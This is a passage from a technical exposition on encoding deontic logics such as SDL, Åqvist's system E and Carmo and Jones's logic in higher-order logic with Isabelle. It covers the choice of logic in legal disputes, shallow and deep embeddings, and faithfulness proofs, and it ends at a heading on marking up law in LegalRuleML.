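If users can choose a logic, they can choose the one that gives the verdict they want. Suppose the police stop someone driving in fog with failed low beams and the fog lights off. A prosecutor can use G to prove that the driver has broken the law, while a defence lawyer can use F to produce a countermodel showing that this doesn't follow. When O is defined by optimal worlds, the two logics differ only over whether the ranking is transitive, so the verdict depends on whether the user's file includes the one line that assumes transitivity.

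Reasonable logics that agree about almost everything pose more of a danger than logics with absurd results. When Benzmüller and colleagues encoded some data protection rules in SDL, the provers derived a duty to erase a customer's data, a duty to keep the data and a duty to kill somebody called Mary. No company would cite such a derivation in its defence.

Lawyers already choose between interpretations, but they argue for their choices before a judge trained to assess them. Hardly any judge would recognise that a dispute depended on whether a ranking is transitive, and a computer-checked proof may look more neutral than it is.

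The published methods don't rule out this kind of choice. In LogiKEy, users are meant to explore what their logic and their encoded rules imply, and to revise earlier decisions, including the choice of logic, if the results aren't what they expected. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) goes further. Its method is to look for formalisations that make each argument valid, then choose among those according to whether the argument supports or attacks other arguments as intended. This is a sensible way to interpret a philosopher, because one wants to assess the best version of an argument, but in the fog-lights case it could give the prosecutor and the defence lawyer a valid argument each.

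Revising a logic to fit expectations can be legitimate. Logicians gave up on SDL for most purposes because it has consequences nobody accepts, and it is hard to see how else they could have tested it. Such a revision is a problem when the expectation concerns the case in dispute.

Benchmarks help people choose between deontic logics, since they consist of cases on which people already agree. LogiKEy includes a step for testing each logic against them. However, F and G both handle Chisholm's four sentences correctly, so that benchmark gives no reason to prefer either one. A logic can also pass one test and fail a closely related one. For example, the HOL version of Carmo and Jones's logic makes Chisholm's sentences consistent but still yields the duty to burn down the neighbours' house.

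Expectations are better evidence if they come from people with no stake in the result. Before anyone runs the prover, the officials who drafted a traffic law could write down what should follow in 50 imaginary cases. Past court decisions could serve the same purpose. The logic that Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent applied to the German road toll agrees with the court, but the court had already ruled. A logic fixed in advance would provide stronger evidence if it matched decisions its designers hadn't seen. Neither method helps if the drafters never thought about broken headlights and no court has ruled on them.

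Carnap required people to state their methods clearly, which suggests disclosure as a further safeguard. Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto also want logical assumptions to be visible and open to revision. A shared prover makes disclosure more useful, because the other side can easily run the same rules under a different logic. A company should have to disclose every logic it tried, since it could otherwise try six and report only the most convenient one. Even then, a customer without a lawyer or a logician might not be able to challenge the result.

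If several reasonable logics give the same verdict, the choice between them doesn't matter. If they differ, the difference can show what the parties need to argue about. In the fog-lights case, they need to ask whether the permission to drive without low beams leaves in place the duty to use one of the two kinds of light, a question a judge can answer without technical knowledge of logic.

Requiring a conclusion to follow in every logic works only with a limited list of logics. The more logics we include, the fewer conclusions they all share, and Beall and Restall have suggested that the only inference common to all logics might be from a sentence to itself. A defendant could then escape any charge by adding a weak enough logic to the list.

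It would be better, then, for a legislature or regulator to choose the logic for official decisions before disputes arise, much as it chooses legal definitions. It wouldn't have to claim the logic was the correct one, and researchers could go on using others. If someone later found a flaw like the ones in Carmo and Jones's systems, whoever chose the logic could change it for future cases.

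## Translating a deontic logic into higher-order logic

Before a regulator can make one logic official, or a defendant can rerun the rules under another, both logics must be in a form that a prover accepts. Benzmüller and colleagues do this with a shallow embedding, which translates each deontic formula directly into a term of higher-order logic (HOL) that expresses its truth conditions. The embedding defines the deontic operators as functions in HOL, so existing provers and model finders can work with them.

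### Formulas as functions from worlds to truth values

The obvious translation, which treats r as a truth value and O as a function from truth values to truth values, fails because O then gives the same result for every true sentence. Suppose you have returned the car and it is raining. Then if you ought to return the car, it also ought to be raining. In their logic course, Benzmüller and colleagues let students discover the same problem with knowledge. If "Carla knows that" is a function of truth values, then once Carla knows one truth, Isabelle proves that she knows every other. The first translation of out₁ failed for this reason too.

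The remedy is to make each formula a function from worlds to truth values. In HOL, i is the type of worlds, o is the type of truth values, and i → o is the type of these functions. If r has this type, then "r w" means that r is true at world w. Two sentences that are both true at the actual world can now be different functions, because their truth values may differ at other worlds.

In the definitions for SDL, A is a constant for the accessibility relation, so A w v means that v is acceptable from w.

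| In deontic logic | Definition in HOL | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ¬p | λw. ¬(p w) | true at w if p is false at w |
| p ∧ q | λw. p w ∧ q w | true at w if both are |
| p → q | λw. p w → q w | false at w only if p is true there and q is not |
| Op | λw. ∀v. (A w v → p v) | true at w if p is true at every world acceptable from w |
| ⌊p⌋ | ∀w. p w | p is true at every world |

The symbols in the left column belong to the object logic, and those in the middle column to HOL. So the ¬ on the left takes a function and returns a function, while the ¬ in the middle reverses a single truth value. Unlike the other lines, the last does not depend on a world, so ⌊p⌋ is an ordinary HOL statement that a prover can try to prove.

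These lines define the whole of modal logic K. Its axiom and its necessitation rule follow from the definitions, so the file doesn't have to assume them. To get SDL, one adds the assumption that A is serial:

∀w. ∃v. A w v

Axiom D, Op → ¬O¬p, is then a theorem of HOL. The earlier argument from seriality now uses only classical quantifiers. Seriality gives a u with A w u, so ∀v. (A w v → p v) implies p u, which rules out ∀v. (A w v → ¬(p v)).

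Different assumptions about A give different logics. For example, assuming that every world is accessible from itself gives KT, the logic used for out₄. Benzmüller and colleagues report that Isabelle has verified all 15 logics in the standard "cube" of modal logics and the 25 inclusions between them.

The embedding also distinguishes global from local assumptions. The global assumption ⌊r → l⌋ means that at every world, returning the car by noon requires leaving by eleven. The local assumption (¬r) aw, where the constant aw stands for the actual world, means only that you kept the car in the actual world. Isabelle displays the two with nearly identical brackets, differing only in a small subscript on the local one, so it is easy to assume a breach globally by mistake and hard to notice the error.

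### System E

System E needs a betterness relation instead of an accessibility relation. The constant R has the same type as A, but R w v now means that w is at least as good as v. In the paper that introduced LogiKEy, Benzmüller and colleagues define the operators as follows, apart from small changes of notation:

- □p is λx. ∀y. p y
- opt(p) is λv. (p v ∧ ∀y. (p y → R v y))
- O(q|p) is λx. ∀w. (opt(p) w → q w)

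The last two lines are E's truth conditions written as functions. Chisholm's third sentence, that if you don't go you ought not to tell the neighbours you are coming, is O(¬t|¬h). Isabelle can replace each defined symbol in turn:

1. ⌊O(¬t|¬h)⌋ is the starting point.
2. The definition of validity gives ∀x. O(¬t|¬h) x.
3. The definition of O gives ∀x. ∀w. (opt(¬h) w → (¬t) w).
4. Since x no longer occurs in the formula, its quantifier can go, leaving ∀w. (opt(¬h) w → (¬t) w).
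5. The definition of opt gives ∀w. (((¬h) w ∧ ∀y. ((¬h) y → R w y)) → (¬t) w).
6. The definition of negation gives ∀w. ((¬(h w) ∧ ∀y. (¬(h y) → R w y)) → ¬(t w)).

The last line contains no deontic operators. It is a statement of classical logic about three symbols, h, t and R, so a prover needs no special rules for obligation to work on it. To find a four-world model, a model finder has to set 16 truth values for R and four each for h and t. In the model used earlier for Chisholm's set, only world 2 satisfies the condition before the main arrow, and t is false there, so the formula is true.

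Step 4 also shows where E loses factual detachment, since the definition of O(q|p) takes a world x as an argument but does not use it. A designer could make the ranking depend on the world by giving R a third argument, but the result would be a different logic that would need to be studied separately.

Users of E import its Isabelle file of about 30 lines and write formulas such as O(¬t|¬h). Isabelle unfolds the definitions in the background and shows the result only on request. The same definitions work in any proof assistant whose logic includes HOL. Benzmüller and colleagues have moved one of their larger projects, on Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God, to the proof assistant Lean.

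The definitions are short, so variants are easy to try. Parent and Benzmüller defined optimal and maximal worlds in the same file and used Nitpick to check whether the two resulting versions of O are equivalent. A model with one world is enough to show that they are not. If that world isn't at least as good as itself, which E allows, it is not optimal, but it is still maximal because no world is better.

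They also added a rule from the philosopher David Lewis that doesn't need a best world. On Lewis's rule, O(q|p) is true if there are no p-worlds, or if there is a world where p and q are both true and q holds at every p-world at least as good as that one:

λx. ¬(∃v. p v) ∨ ∃v. (p v ∧ q v ∧ ∀y. (R y v → (p y → q y)))

This helps with the debt where a larger payment is always slightly better, so that E makes everything obligatory. Under Lewis's rule you ought to pay something, because every world better than one where you pay is also one where you pay. You have no duty to burn the money, but for every amount, you have a duty to pay more, and you can't fulfil all of those duties together. Isabelle confirmed that a conflict of duties makes everything obligatory under the rule for maximal worlds, and Nitpick found a countermodel to this under Lewis's rule.

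### Carmo and Jones: constants governed by axioms

In E, the definition of O does all the work and the file assumes nothing about R. Carmo and Jones's logic can't be embedded this way, because their function ob could be almost anything until one adds their conditions. Benzmüller and colleagues introduce three constants:

- av w v means that v is an actual version of w.
- pv w v means that v is a potential version of w.
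- ob X Y means that the proposition Y is obligatory in the context X.

Contexts and propositions are sets of worlds, so X and Y both have type i → o. The operators are then:

- O(q|p) is λw. ob p q
- Oₐq is λw. (ob (av w) q ∧ ∃v. (av w v ∧ ¬(q v)))
- Oₚq is the same with pv in place of av

In the second line, the set av w serves directly as a context.

The five conditions on ob become HOL axioms, and av and pv need three more. Narrowing, for instance, becomes the following axiom, in which Y is the narrower context and Z the obligation:

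∀X Y Z. ((∀w. (Y w → X w)) ∧ ob X Z ∧ ∃w. (Y w ∧ Z w)) → ob Y Z

First-order logic cannot quantify over sets of worlds, or over sets of propositions, as the combination condition does. In HOL, both kinds of condition take a few lines and stay close to what Carmo and Jones wrote.

Axioms can introduce a contradiction, unlike definitions, which only introduce abbreviations. If the eight axioms contradicted each other, every formula would be provable. A model finder can rule this out by finding one model that satisfies them all. Such a model doesn't show that the axioms are reasonable, and these still imply Kjos-Hanssen's duty to burn down the neighbours' house.

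Provers can also perform worse. When E's operators are unfolded, the remaining quantifiers range over worlds. With Carmo and Jones's axioms, a prover may have to instantiate X or Y with a suitable set of worlds, which is much harder to find than a single world.

### Quantifiers, and who or what exists

Real rules concern every customer, record or building, so they need quantifiers. HOL treats "for all x, p x" as a test applied to the function λx. p x, which asks whether the function returns true for every x. The deontic quantifier does the same at each world. If Φ is a function that takes a thing and returns a formula, then:

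∀Φ is λw. ∀x. Φ x w

Lambda notation already binds x. Isabelle also lets x have any type, so this one line covers quantification over people, over records and over properties of people.

With this definition, x ranges over the same things at every world, which logicians call a constant domain. This can cause problems in legal applications. Suppose a fire code requires every building to have a fire escape. If f x means that building x has one, the rule can be written as ∀x. O(f x). The domain includes a tower that was designed but never built. The tower has no fire escape, so O(f x) ∧ ¬f x is true of it, and a program that looks for breaches will report one.

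Varying domains avoid this. Benzmüller and colleagues add a predicate for which things exist at which worlds, and restrict the quantifier to them. For buildings, with "built" as that predicate, the new quantifier is:

∀*Φ is λw. ∀x. (built x w → Φ x w)

The quantifier no longer ranges over the unbuilt tower, but its position, which made no difference before, now matters. With a constant domain, "for every building, it ought to have a fire escape" and "it ought to be that every building has a fire escape" are equivalent, since both require f x for every x at every acceptable world. With varying domains, they can differ in what they require. Suppose someone has put up a building illegally, so that it exists in none of the acceptable worlds. O(∀*x. f x) quantifies only over the buildings in those worlds, so it doesn't require this one to have a fire escape.

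Moving the quantifier outside gives ∀*x. O(f x), which does cover the illegal building but leads to a contradiction in SDL. A building can only have a fire escape if it exists, so O(f x) implies that the illegal building ought to exist, when it also ought not to. The example of the cottage that must have no fence or a white one has the same structure. The rule should be formalized as a conditional obligation, which in E is ∀*x. O(f x | built x), meaning that a building ought to have a fire escape given that it exists.

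The LogiKEy file for E uses constant domains, though Benzmüller and colleagues note that a few more lines would add varying domains. They advise anyone who formalises a legal text to check which kind of domain each quantifier needs, which a statute is unlikely to specify.

### Combining obligation with other notions

Combining logics is easy when each operator is a function on the same type. To add knowledge to SDL, one introduces a second relation, K-access, that links w to the worlds an agent can't rule out at w, and defines "the agent knows that p" as truth at all of those worlds. The bank guard who ought to know that a robbery is taking place then gets this formula, with B for the second relation and r for the robbery:

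λw. ∀v. (A w v → ∀u. (B v u → r u))

Knowledge implies truth only if B links each world to itself. Given that assumption, we can take u to be v, so r is true at every acceptable world and there ought to be a robbery. This is Åqvist's puzzle again, because an embedding reproduces the logic it encodes, including its paradoxes.

Some combinations of logics need formulas to take an extra parameter. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) formalised the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that all such agents have rights to freedom and well-being. Because the argument is in the first person, and what "I" refers to depends on who is speaking, they added a type c for contexts of speech, each with a speaker and a world, and made every formula a function of type c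 → i → o. They added a context parameter to each of Carmo and Jones's operators. For example, O(q|p) became λc w. ob (p c) (q c).

This project needs the quantifiers. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller define a person's right to something as an obligation that nobody interferes with it, which puts a quantifier over people inside the deontic operator. Another premise, that freedom and well-being are needed for any purpose, quantifies over purposes, which are properties. Isabelle verified the argument after they repaired some minor gaps.

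Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also had to check that the parts worked together. In a logic of contexts, a sentence is valid if it is true in every context at that context's own world. Using Nitpick, they found a model with one context and two worlds in which a sentence was true at the context's own world but false at the other. Necessitation therefore failed for the ordinary necessity operators, so they introduced another operator for which it holds. They also used Nitpick to confirm that the combined logic doesn't make every true sentence obligatory.

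Obligations on particular agents take more work to translate, because O doesn't specify who has to act. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) describes experiments on the European Union's artificial intelligence law. The existing SDL file was enough to encode parts of Article 5, which prohibits certain AI systems, and a dyadic logic handled selected contrary-to-duty rules. Duties of particular agents required a new embedding of a logic with time and an operator for "the agent sees to it that".

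### Why undecidability often does little harm

Although HOL is undecidable, an embedded formula uses only a small part of it. In SDL, ⌊O(p ∧ q)⌋ unfolds to:

∀w. ∀v. (¬(A w v) ∨ (p v ∧ q v))

This belongs to the guarded fragment of first-order logic, which is decidable. In that fragment, a relation such as A w v restricts each quantifier and contains the free variables of the quantified formula. Benzmüller and colleagues rely on specialised tools for such problems, namely first-order provers, SAT solvers for propositional logic, and SMT solvers, which add methods for equality, arithmetic and similar theories.

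The formulas of E aren't guarded. In opt, the part ∀y. (p y → R w y) restricts y by a condition that doesn't mention w. But E's operators never need more than two variables at once, and first-order logic with two variables is decidable too. Parent and Benzmüller report that the solver CVC4 took 1 millisecond to prove E's axiom that O(q|p) implies □O(q|p), and 10 milliseconds to prove the axiom that O(r|p ∧ q) implies O(q → r|p).

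Stating that a ranking is transitive takes three variables, which puts it outside both fragments. System G requires a transitive ranking and is still decidable, so a decidable logic does not always translate into one of the well-known decidable fragments. Quantified rules also lose the guarantee, since SDL with quantifiers over individuals contains first-order logic. The guarantee returns if the file lists every customer and record by name, because a quantifier over them then amounts to a long conjunction, but proving anything this way would be impractical for a company with a million customers.

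Even on a decidable problem, the prover may also fail to give an answer, because its procedure doesn't always finish or because it reaches its time limit first. The fast run times for E come from short formulas, so they show that the translation itself adds little run time. They are little evidence of how the prover would perform on a statute with hundreds of clauses.

### What a transitive ranking adds

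Since the embedding puts a logic's semantics inside HOL, a prover can also answer questions about the logic itself. Benzmüller and colleagues tried this with a principle that Lewis labelled CV:

(O(q|p) ∧ ¬O(¬r|p)) → O(q|p ∧ r)

The second part, ¬O(¬r|p), means that r is permitted given p. The fog-light example uses this inference, where p stands for poor visibility, q for using at least one of the two kinds of light, and r for driving without low beams.

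Isabelle proves CV automatically when R is transitive, and the argument is short enough to do by hand:

- Since r is permitted given p, some optimal p-world b has r true.
- Let w be any optimal world for p ∧ r. Then w is at least as good as b.
- As b is at least as good as every p-world, transitivity makes w at least as good as every p-world.
- So w is an optimal p-world, and q is true there.

The converse, that CV makes R transitive, was easier for Nitpick to refute than it may appear. Isabelle treats the letters in an assumption as fixed, so the file assumes CV only for three particular propositions p, q and r. Any non-transitive ranking is then a counterexample if p is impossible, because CV is trivially true in that case. A proper test assumes CV for all p, q and r, which HOL can express.

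Even then, CV can hold without R being transitive. Take two worlds, each at least as good as the other, but neither at least as good as itself. R isn't transitive here. No condition has an optimal world, so every conditional obligation is true, nothing is permitted, and CV holds vacuously.

But suppose every possible condition does have an optimal world, as system F requires. If r is true at an optimal p-world, CV implies that every optimal world for p ∧ r is also optimal for p, because q can be the proposition true at exactly the optimal p-worlds. Let a be at least as good as b, and b at least as good as c, and let p be true at just these three worlds, so that at least one of them is optimal for p.

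- If c is optimal, then b is too, because b is optimal when the choice is between b and c.
- If b is optimal, then a is too, because a is optimal when the choice is between a and b.

In every case a is optimal, so a is at least as good as c. Within F, then, CV holds if and only if transitivity does, so the dispute over the fog lights is about whether to assume transitivity.

Parent and Benzmüller ran similar tests on the other systems. Isabelle proved each axiom from the matching property of the ranking, and it confirmed that with maximal worlds the axiom for G needs totality as well as transitivity. Nitpick refuted all the converses, but again only with the axioms assumed for fixed propositions. At least one converse, the one for system F, is true when the axiom is assumed for all propositions. F's axiom is ◇p → (O(q|p) → P(q|p)). If some possible p had no best world, O(q|p) and O(¬q|p)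 would both be true, and the axiom would fail for p. So assuming the axiom for all propositions guarantees a best world for every possible condition.

Parent and Benzmüller say the missing converses are why they can't yet verify in Isabelle which of these systems contain which others, as has been done for the modal cube. Adding a quantifier over propositions should make some of that verification possible. Nitpick's countermodels were correct, but the questions it was given differed slightly from the ones in the surrounding text, which is a reason for anyone reading such files to compare the two.

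### LogiKEy's layers

LogiKEy has four layers, shown here for the smart home that Benzmüller and colleagues use as an example:

| Layer | Contents | In a smart home |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The meta-logic | HOL, as implemented in Isabelle/HOL |
| L1 | One or more object logics | System E |
| L2 | A theory of some field, such as a set of laws | Data protection rules written in E |
| L3 | An application | A check on each action before the home carries it out |

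The checker only tests proposed actions against the encoded rules, so it doesn't have to replace the system that plans the home's actions. That system can work in any way, including by machine learning.

A file at one layer imports files from the layer below, so changing the logic can be as simple as changing one line. Benzmüller and Parent (2018), in *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning*, did this for SDL and for Carmo and Jones's logic by giving both files the same symbol for unconditional obligation. The symbol stands for O in the SDL file and for O(p|⊤) in the Carmo and Jones file, so the rules don't have to change. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) also uses SDL and system E interchangeably, to check the reasoning of language models.

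Swapping one deontic logic for another works only if both can express the rules. A file that uses O(q|p) can't simply import SDL, which has no such operator. Someone would have to choose between O(p → q) and p → O(q) for each conditional obligation. In Chisholm's puzzle, that choice determines whether the sentences are inconsistent or one of them follows from another.

Before a logic is used, its designer is supposed to look for a model of the definitions, derive the known axioms from them, prove that the embedding is faithful, and test the logic on standard puzzles. At L2, one decides how much detail the rules need, what kinds of things they mention, and which notions besides obligation they involve. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller began at this layer with Gewirth's text, but had to return to L1 to add contexts because some of its premises are in the first person.

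An unexpected answer at L3 may come from mistaken rules, a missing fact or an unsuitable logic. Isabelle's proofs help to find the cause because they list the assumptions they used. If a proof of an absurd duty depends on axiom D, for instance, the logic may well be the cause. The designer then changes L1 and reruns everything above it.

Parent and Benzmüller followed this route with Derek Parfit's puzzle about three populations. The first is small and very happy. The second adds people whose lives are less good but still worth living, and it seems no worse than the first. The third has as many people as the second, all equally well off and with more total well-being, and it seems better than the second. Yet many people think the third is worse than the first. A transitive ranking can't accommodate all three judgements, and some philosophers have responded by giving up transitivity altogether.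 After encoding the puzzle in Isabelle, Parent and Benzmüller tried assumptions about R that are weaker than transitivity. One was that there are no cycles in which each world is strictly better than the next. Stating this requires defining a chain of any finite length, which is possible in HOL for the same reason that defining "ancestor" is. This assumption removed the conflict, but the conflict remained under another well-known weakening, which allows for differences too small to notice.

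## Proving that the translation preserves the logic

When Isabelle proves a translated formula, its kernel checks every step in HOL, but not whether the translation matches the original deontic logic. If a definition in the file for system E is wrong, Isabelle may prove formulas that aren't theorems of E, even though each proof is correct in HOL. This happened with the first translation of out₁. To rule out such errors, one has to prove that the translation is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in the object logic exactly when its translation is valid in HOL. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* treats such a proof as the main criterion of success for any logic at LogiKEy's layer L1.

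### The theorem for system E

Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2019), in *Åqvist’s Dyadic Deontic Logic E in HOL*, proved the following theorem for E:

A formula p is valid in all preference models if and only if ⌊p⌋ is valid in all Henkin models of HOL.

Henkin models are a kind of interpretation of HOL, explained below. Each direction of the theorem has its own use:

- If ⌊p⌋ is valid in HOL, then p is valid in E. So when a prover proves ⌊p⌋, p is a theorem of E.
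- If p is valid in E, then ⌊p⌋ is valid in HOL. So the translation loses no theorems, and when a model finder refutes ⌊p⌋, p is not a theorem of E.

The theorem covers single formulas, but people usually reason from a list of rules and facts. If the list is finite, one can join its members into a conjunction and use that as the antecedent of a conditional. For example, Chisholm's four sentences imply O¬t exactly when the conditional from their conjunction to O¬t is valid. A global assumption goes into the conjunction with a box in front, because E's box covers every world in the model.

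### How the proof works

The proof turns any countermodel on one side into a countermodel on the other. Suppose p fails at some world of a preference model. One builds an HOL model from it as follows:

- The type i contains the worlds of the preference model.
- R w v is true when w is at least as good as v.
- Each basic sentence, such as h, is the function that returns true at the worlds where h is true.

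The file defines the operators in terms of the worlds, the ranking and the truth values, so they require no further choices. In the other direction, the HOL model determines all three.

It remains to show that every formula has the same truth value at the same world in both models. There are infinitely many formulas, so the proof uses induction. It shows that basic sentences agree, and then that each operator preserves agreement. For O(¬t|¬h) the argument runs like this:

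- h and t agree by construction.
- ¬h is true in the preference model wherever h is false, and the HOL definition λw. ¬(h w) gives the same result. So ¬h agrees, and so does ¬t.
- The two models therefore have the same ¬h-worlds. Since they also have the same ranking, opt(¬h) picks out the same best worlds in both.
- In both models, O(¬t|¬h) is true if ¬t is true at all those best worlds.

The general step for O(q|p) is the same, with any two formulas that already agree in place of ¬h and ¬t.

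In 2018 Benzmüller and colleagues proved a similar theorem for Carmo and Jones's logic. That proof is longer because the embedding has eight axioms as well as definitions, and one must also show that an HOL model built from a Carmo and Jones model satisfies every axiom.

### Why the theorem uses Henkin models

HOL can quantify over sets of worlds, so an interpretation has to specify which sets exist. A standard model includes every set of worlds. A Henkin model, named after the logician Leon Henkin, may omit some sets, but every HOL term must still denote something in the model, so the model must contain any set that a term describes.

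Complete proof systems exist for Henkin models, so if p is valid in E, then ⌊p⌋ has a proof, which a complete prover would find given enough time. Standard models look more natural, but a theorem about them wouldn't support that conclusion, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no proof system can derive every formula valid in all standard models.

The sets missing from a Henkin model make no difference to E, whose operators quantify only over worlds, but they matter for Carmo and Jones's axioms, which quantify over sets. A Henkin model defines ob only for the sets it contains, while Carmo and Jones's conditions apply to every set of worlds. Building one of their models from an infinite Henkin model therefore requires extending ob to the missing sets without breaking any of these conditions.

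With finitely many worlds, no sets are missing, because a term can describe any set by listing its members. For example, λw. (w = a ∨ w = b) describes the set containing only the worlds a and b. The countermodels Nitpick finds for E are finite, so they refute a formula on either reading, and one can read a preference model directly from the output. Searching only finite models is also enough in principle, since every formula that is invalid in E fails in some finite model.

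### What paper proofs leave unchecked

These theorems are about the definitions printed in a paper. Someone still has to type those definitions into Isabelle, and a mistake in typing them makes the file wrong even though the theorem is true. Benzmüller and colleagues say that pen-and-paper proofs of faithfulness exist for many LogiKEy logics, but that nobody had done them in Isabelle until recently.

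The 2018 paper on Carmo and Jones contains two slips. The induction step for O(q|p) swaps the condition and the obligation, and swapping them back repairs the proof. The second slip is in the widening axiom, which carries an obligation in context X over, in a weakened form, to any wider context Z. The printed axiom expresses "wider" as ∀X. (X w → Z w), which is true whenever Z contains w. The clause should be ∀w. (X w → Z w), which is the version the paper's own proof uses.

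Suppose someone copied the printed axiom into Isabelle, which reads a leftover variable such as w as "for any w". The axiom would then apply to every context with at least one world in it, whether or not it was wider than X. This has a drastic consequence:

- Suppose q is obligatory in X, but false at some worlds in X. By relevance, we can ignore any q-worlds outside X.
- Let Z be the set of worlds in X where q is false. The faulty axiom makes q obligatory in Z.
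- No world in Z satisfies q, so by relevance the impossible proposition is obligatory in Z.
- The possibility condition rules this out.

So nothing that was obligatory in a context could be false anywhere in it, and nobody could ever violate a duty.

Two of the usual tests would miss this mistake. Nitpick would still find a model of the axioms, since a model without any obligations satisfies them. The known theorems of the logic would still be provable, because the faulty axiom implies the correct one. Chisholm's four sentences would reveal the mistake. They are consistent in Carmo and Jones's logic, but with the faulty axiom, O(h|⊤) would make h true at every world, which contradicts ¬h. A file therefore also needs tests of what should not follow.

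For E, Benzmüller and colleagues ran both kinds of test. Sledgehammer proved each of E's axioms and rules from the definitions in the file, so the file validates every theorem of E. Parent had already proved that these theorems include every formula valid in all preference models, so the test covers one direction of faithfulness for the file itself.

Finitely many tests cannot establish the other direction, that the file proves nothing beyond the logic's own theorems, but they can check particular cases. In system G, □p is equivalent to O(⊥|¬p), where ⊥ is a contradiction. The equivalence should fail in E, because there O(⊥|¬p) is also true when ¬p is possible but there is no best world where it holds. Nitpick found a countermodel to the equivalence in E.

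Some errors would pass every test of this kind. If someone typed R y v instead of R v y in the definition of opt, the same formulas would be valid, because E places no conditions on R, so the reversed ranking is also permitted. But anyone who read a ranking off a countermodel would get it in reverse order.

### Proving faithfulness inside Isabelle

To check a faithfulness proof, Isabelle needs definitions of both the object logic and its translation. A shallow embedding provides only the translation, so there are no formulas to do induction on. A deep embedding represents formulas as a data type, built from basic sentences by the operators, and defines truth by recursion over that type.

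Benzmüller (2025), in *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL*, put a deep embedding of the modal logic K beside two shallow ones. They differ in how much of the model each formula carries with it. With the box read as O, the formula Or, "you ought to return the car by noon", becomes:

| Embedding | What Or is | Where the model comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | A piece of data, the operator O applied to the symbol r | A separate definition makes it true at w in the model ⟨W, A, V⟩ if r is true at every v in W with A w v |
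| Maximally shallow | λW A V w. ∀v. (W v ∧ A w v → V r v) | The whole model is an argument of the function |
| Minimally shallow | λw. ∀v. (A w v → V r v) | A and V are constants in the file, and every object of the type of worlds counts as a world |

Here W is the set of worlds, A the accessibility relation, and V r v means that r is true at v. The embeddings of SDL and E described earlier are close to the minimal kind.

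The deep definition follows the textbook one line by line, so a reader can easily compare them. Benzmüller defined a function that translates each deep formula into its shallow counterpart, and Isabelle proved that the two agree. They agree at every world of every model for the maximal version, and in whatever model the constants A and V describe for the minimal version. Each proof is a short command that applies induction and leaves the cases to Isabelle's automatic methods. The agreement doesn't depend on any property of A, so it also holds when A is serial, as SDL requires.

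The shallow versions are still useful for finding proofs. On 38 valid statements, Sledgehammer found proofs for 36 with the minimal embedding, 34 with the maximal and 33 with the deep one. Nitpick refuted all five invalid statements with the minimal and deep embeddings and four with the maximal. Benzmüller considers such simple examples inconclusive, but the result is unsurprising because the minimal embedding gives the provers shorter formulas.

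### Quantifiers, sets and dyadic logics

In *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (July 2026), Benzmüller and Kirchner extended the method to modal logic with quantifiers over individuals. The deep embedding now contains named variables, so they first had to develop a theory of substitution to ensure that replacing one variable with another doesn't change what a quantifier refers to.

Large domains caused a harder problem. In the deep embedding, "there is an x" ranges over the whole domain, which may be uncountable, like the real numbers. The minimal embedding reaches individuals only through the values of its variables, and it has only as many variables as there are natural numbers. It could therefore miss the only individual that makes a formula true. Benzmüller and Kirchner solved this by proving a version of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem in Isabelle, in about 350 lines. By this theorem, every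 model contains a countable model in which the same formulas are true.

They also let the model vary in the minimal embedding instead of fixing it with constants. A formula is then valid in the deep embedding exactly when it is valid under every interpretation of the minimal one, so a proof in the minimal embedding carries over to the deep one in a single line. They assume a constant domain and leave varying domains to future work.

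Two months later, Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026), in *Monadic Second-Order Logic in HOL*, treated a logic that quantifies over sets of individuals. The claim that every set has a complement, containing everything not in it, is valid if all sets count. It fails if a model may contain any collection of sets, because the model may then leave out the complement. Nitpick returned only a "potential" countermodel to the claim in this second case. The embedding has infinitely many variables and Nitpick examines finitely many, so a finite countermodel is not automatically safe here, although it is for E.

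As of December 2026, no dyadic deontic logic appears to have a machine-checked proof of faithfulness. In May Benzmüller and colleagues listed only propositional and first-order modal logic as done, and called the extension to other logics a high priority. System E looks easier than first-order modal logic because its language has no quantifiers and a deep embedding would need just one new kind of formula, O(q|p). The induction step for that formula is already written out on paper. Carmo and Jones's logic would take more work because of the conditions on ob.

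### What faithfulness does not guarantee

A faithful embedding reproduces the faults of the logic it copies. When Nitpick searched for a model of Chisholm's sentences in E, it found one with four worlds, none of which was at least as good as itself. No condition had a best world, so everything was obligatory, and the three obligations in Chisholm's sentences were true only for that reason. E allows such models, so the embedding was working correctly. Benzmüller and colleagues avoided them by requiring a best world for every possible condition, which amounts to using system F, and by requiring a world for each combination of going and telling.

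The theorem also starts from a formula, so it can't show that the formula fits the law. The rule that a company must erase data it has processed unlawfully is O(e|¬l). If someone types O(¬l|e) instead, the rule becomes that a company that erases data ought to have processed it unlawfully, and the translation will preserve the error. A correct formula may also fall outside the theorem, because the 2019 proof covers only propositional E. Benzmüller and colleagues left quantifiers for later work.

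Consistency must be checked separately. Like the axioms for Carmo and Jones's logic, the rules and facts that users add in the higher layers can introduce a contradiction. For example, the data protection rules are contradictory in F once it is settled that the company has processed the data unlawfully. Isabelle could then prove every formula, and the translation would still be faithful, because every formula also follows from those premises in F. A model search should therefore be run after every change to the rules or facts, not just after the logic is written.

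## From a legal rule to a prover's input file

A proof of faithfulness starts from a formula, but legislators write laws in ordinary language. Steen and Fuenmayor built a chain of tools that does part of the translation. The tools take a law that somebody has marked up in LegalRuleML, a standard format for legal rules, and return a prover's answer.

| Step | Input | Output | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
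| 1 | A LegalRuleML document | The same rules in Normative Meta Form (NMF), with no logic chosen | tptp-utils |
| 2 | The NMF file and a line naming a deontic logic | A problem in that logic | Logic embedding tool |
| 3 | The problem in the deontic logic | A problem in HOL | Logic embedding tool |
| 4 | The problem in HOL | A proof, or no answer | Leo-III or another higher-order prover |

Leo-III includes the embedding tool, so users can also give it the output of step 2 directly.

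Steen and Fuenmayor tried the chain on Chisholm's four sentences. They report that the SDL version is inconsistent, while the dyadic versions allow consistent conclusions. This contrast depends on how the files record the fact that you don't go.

### Marking up the law

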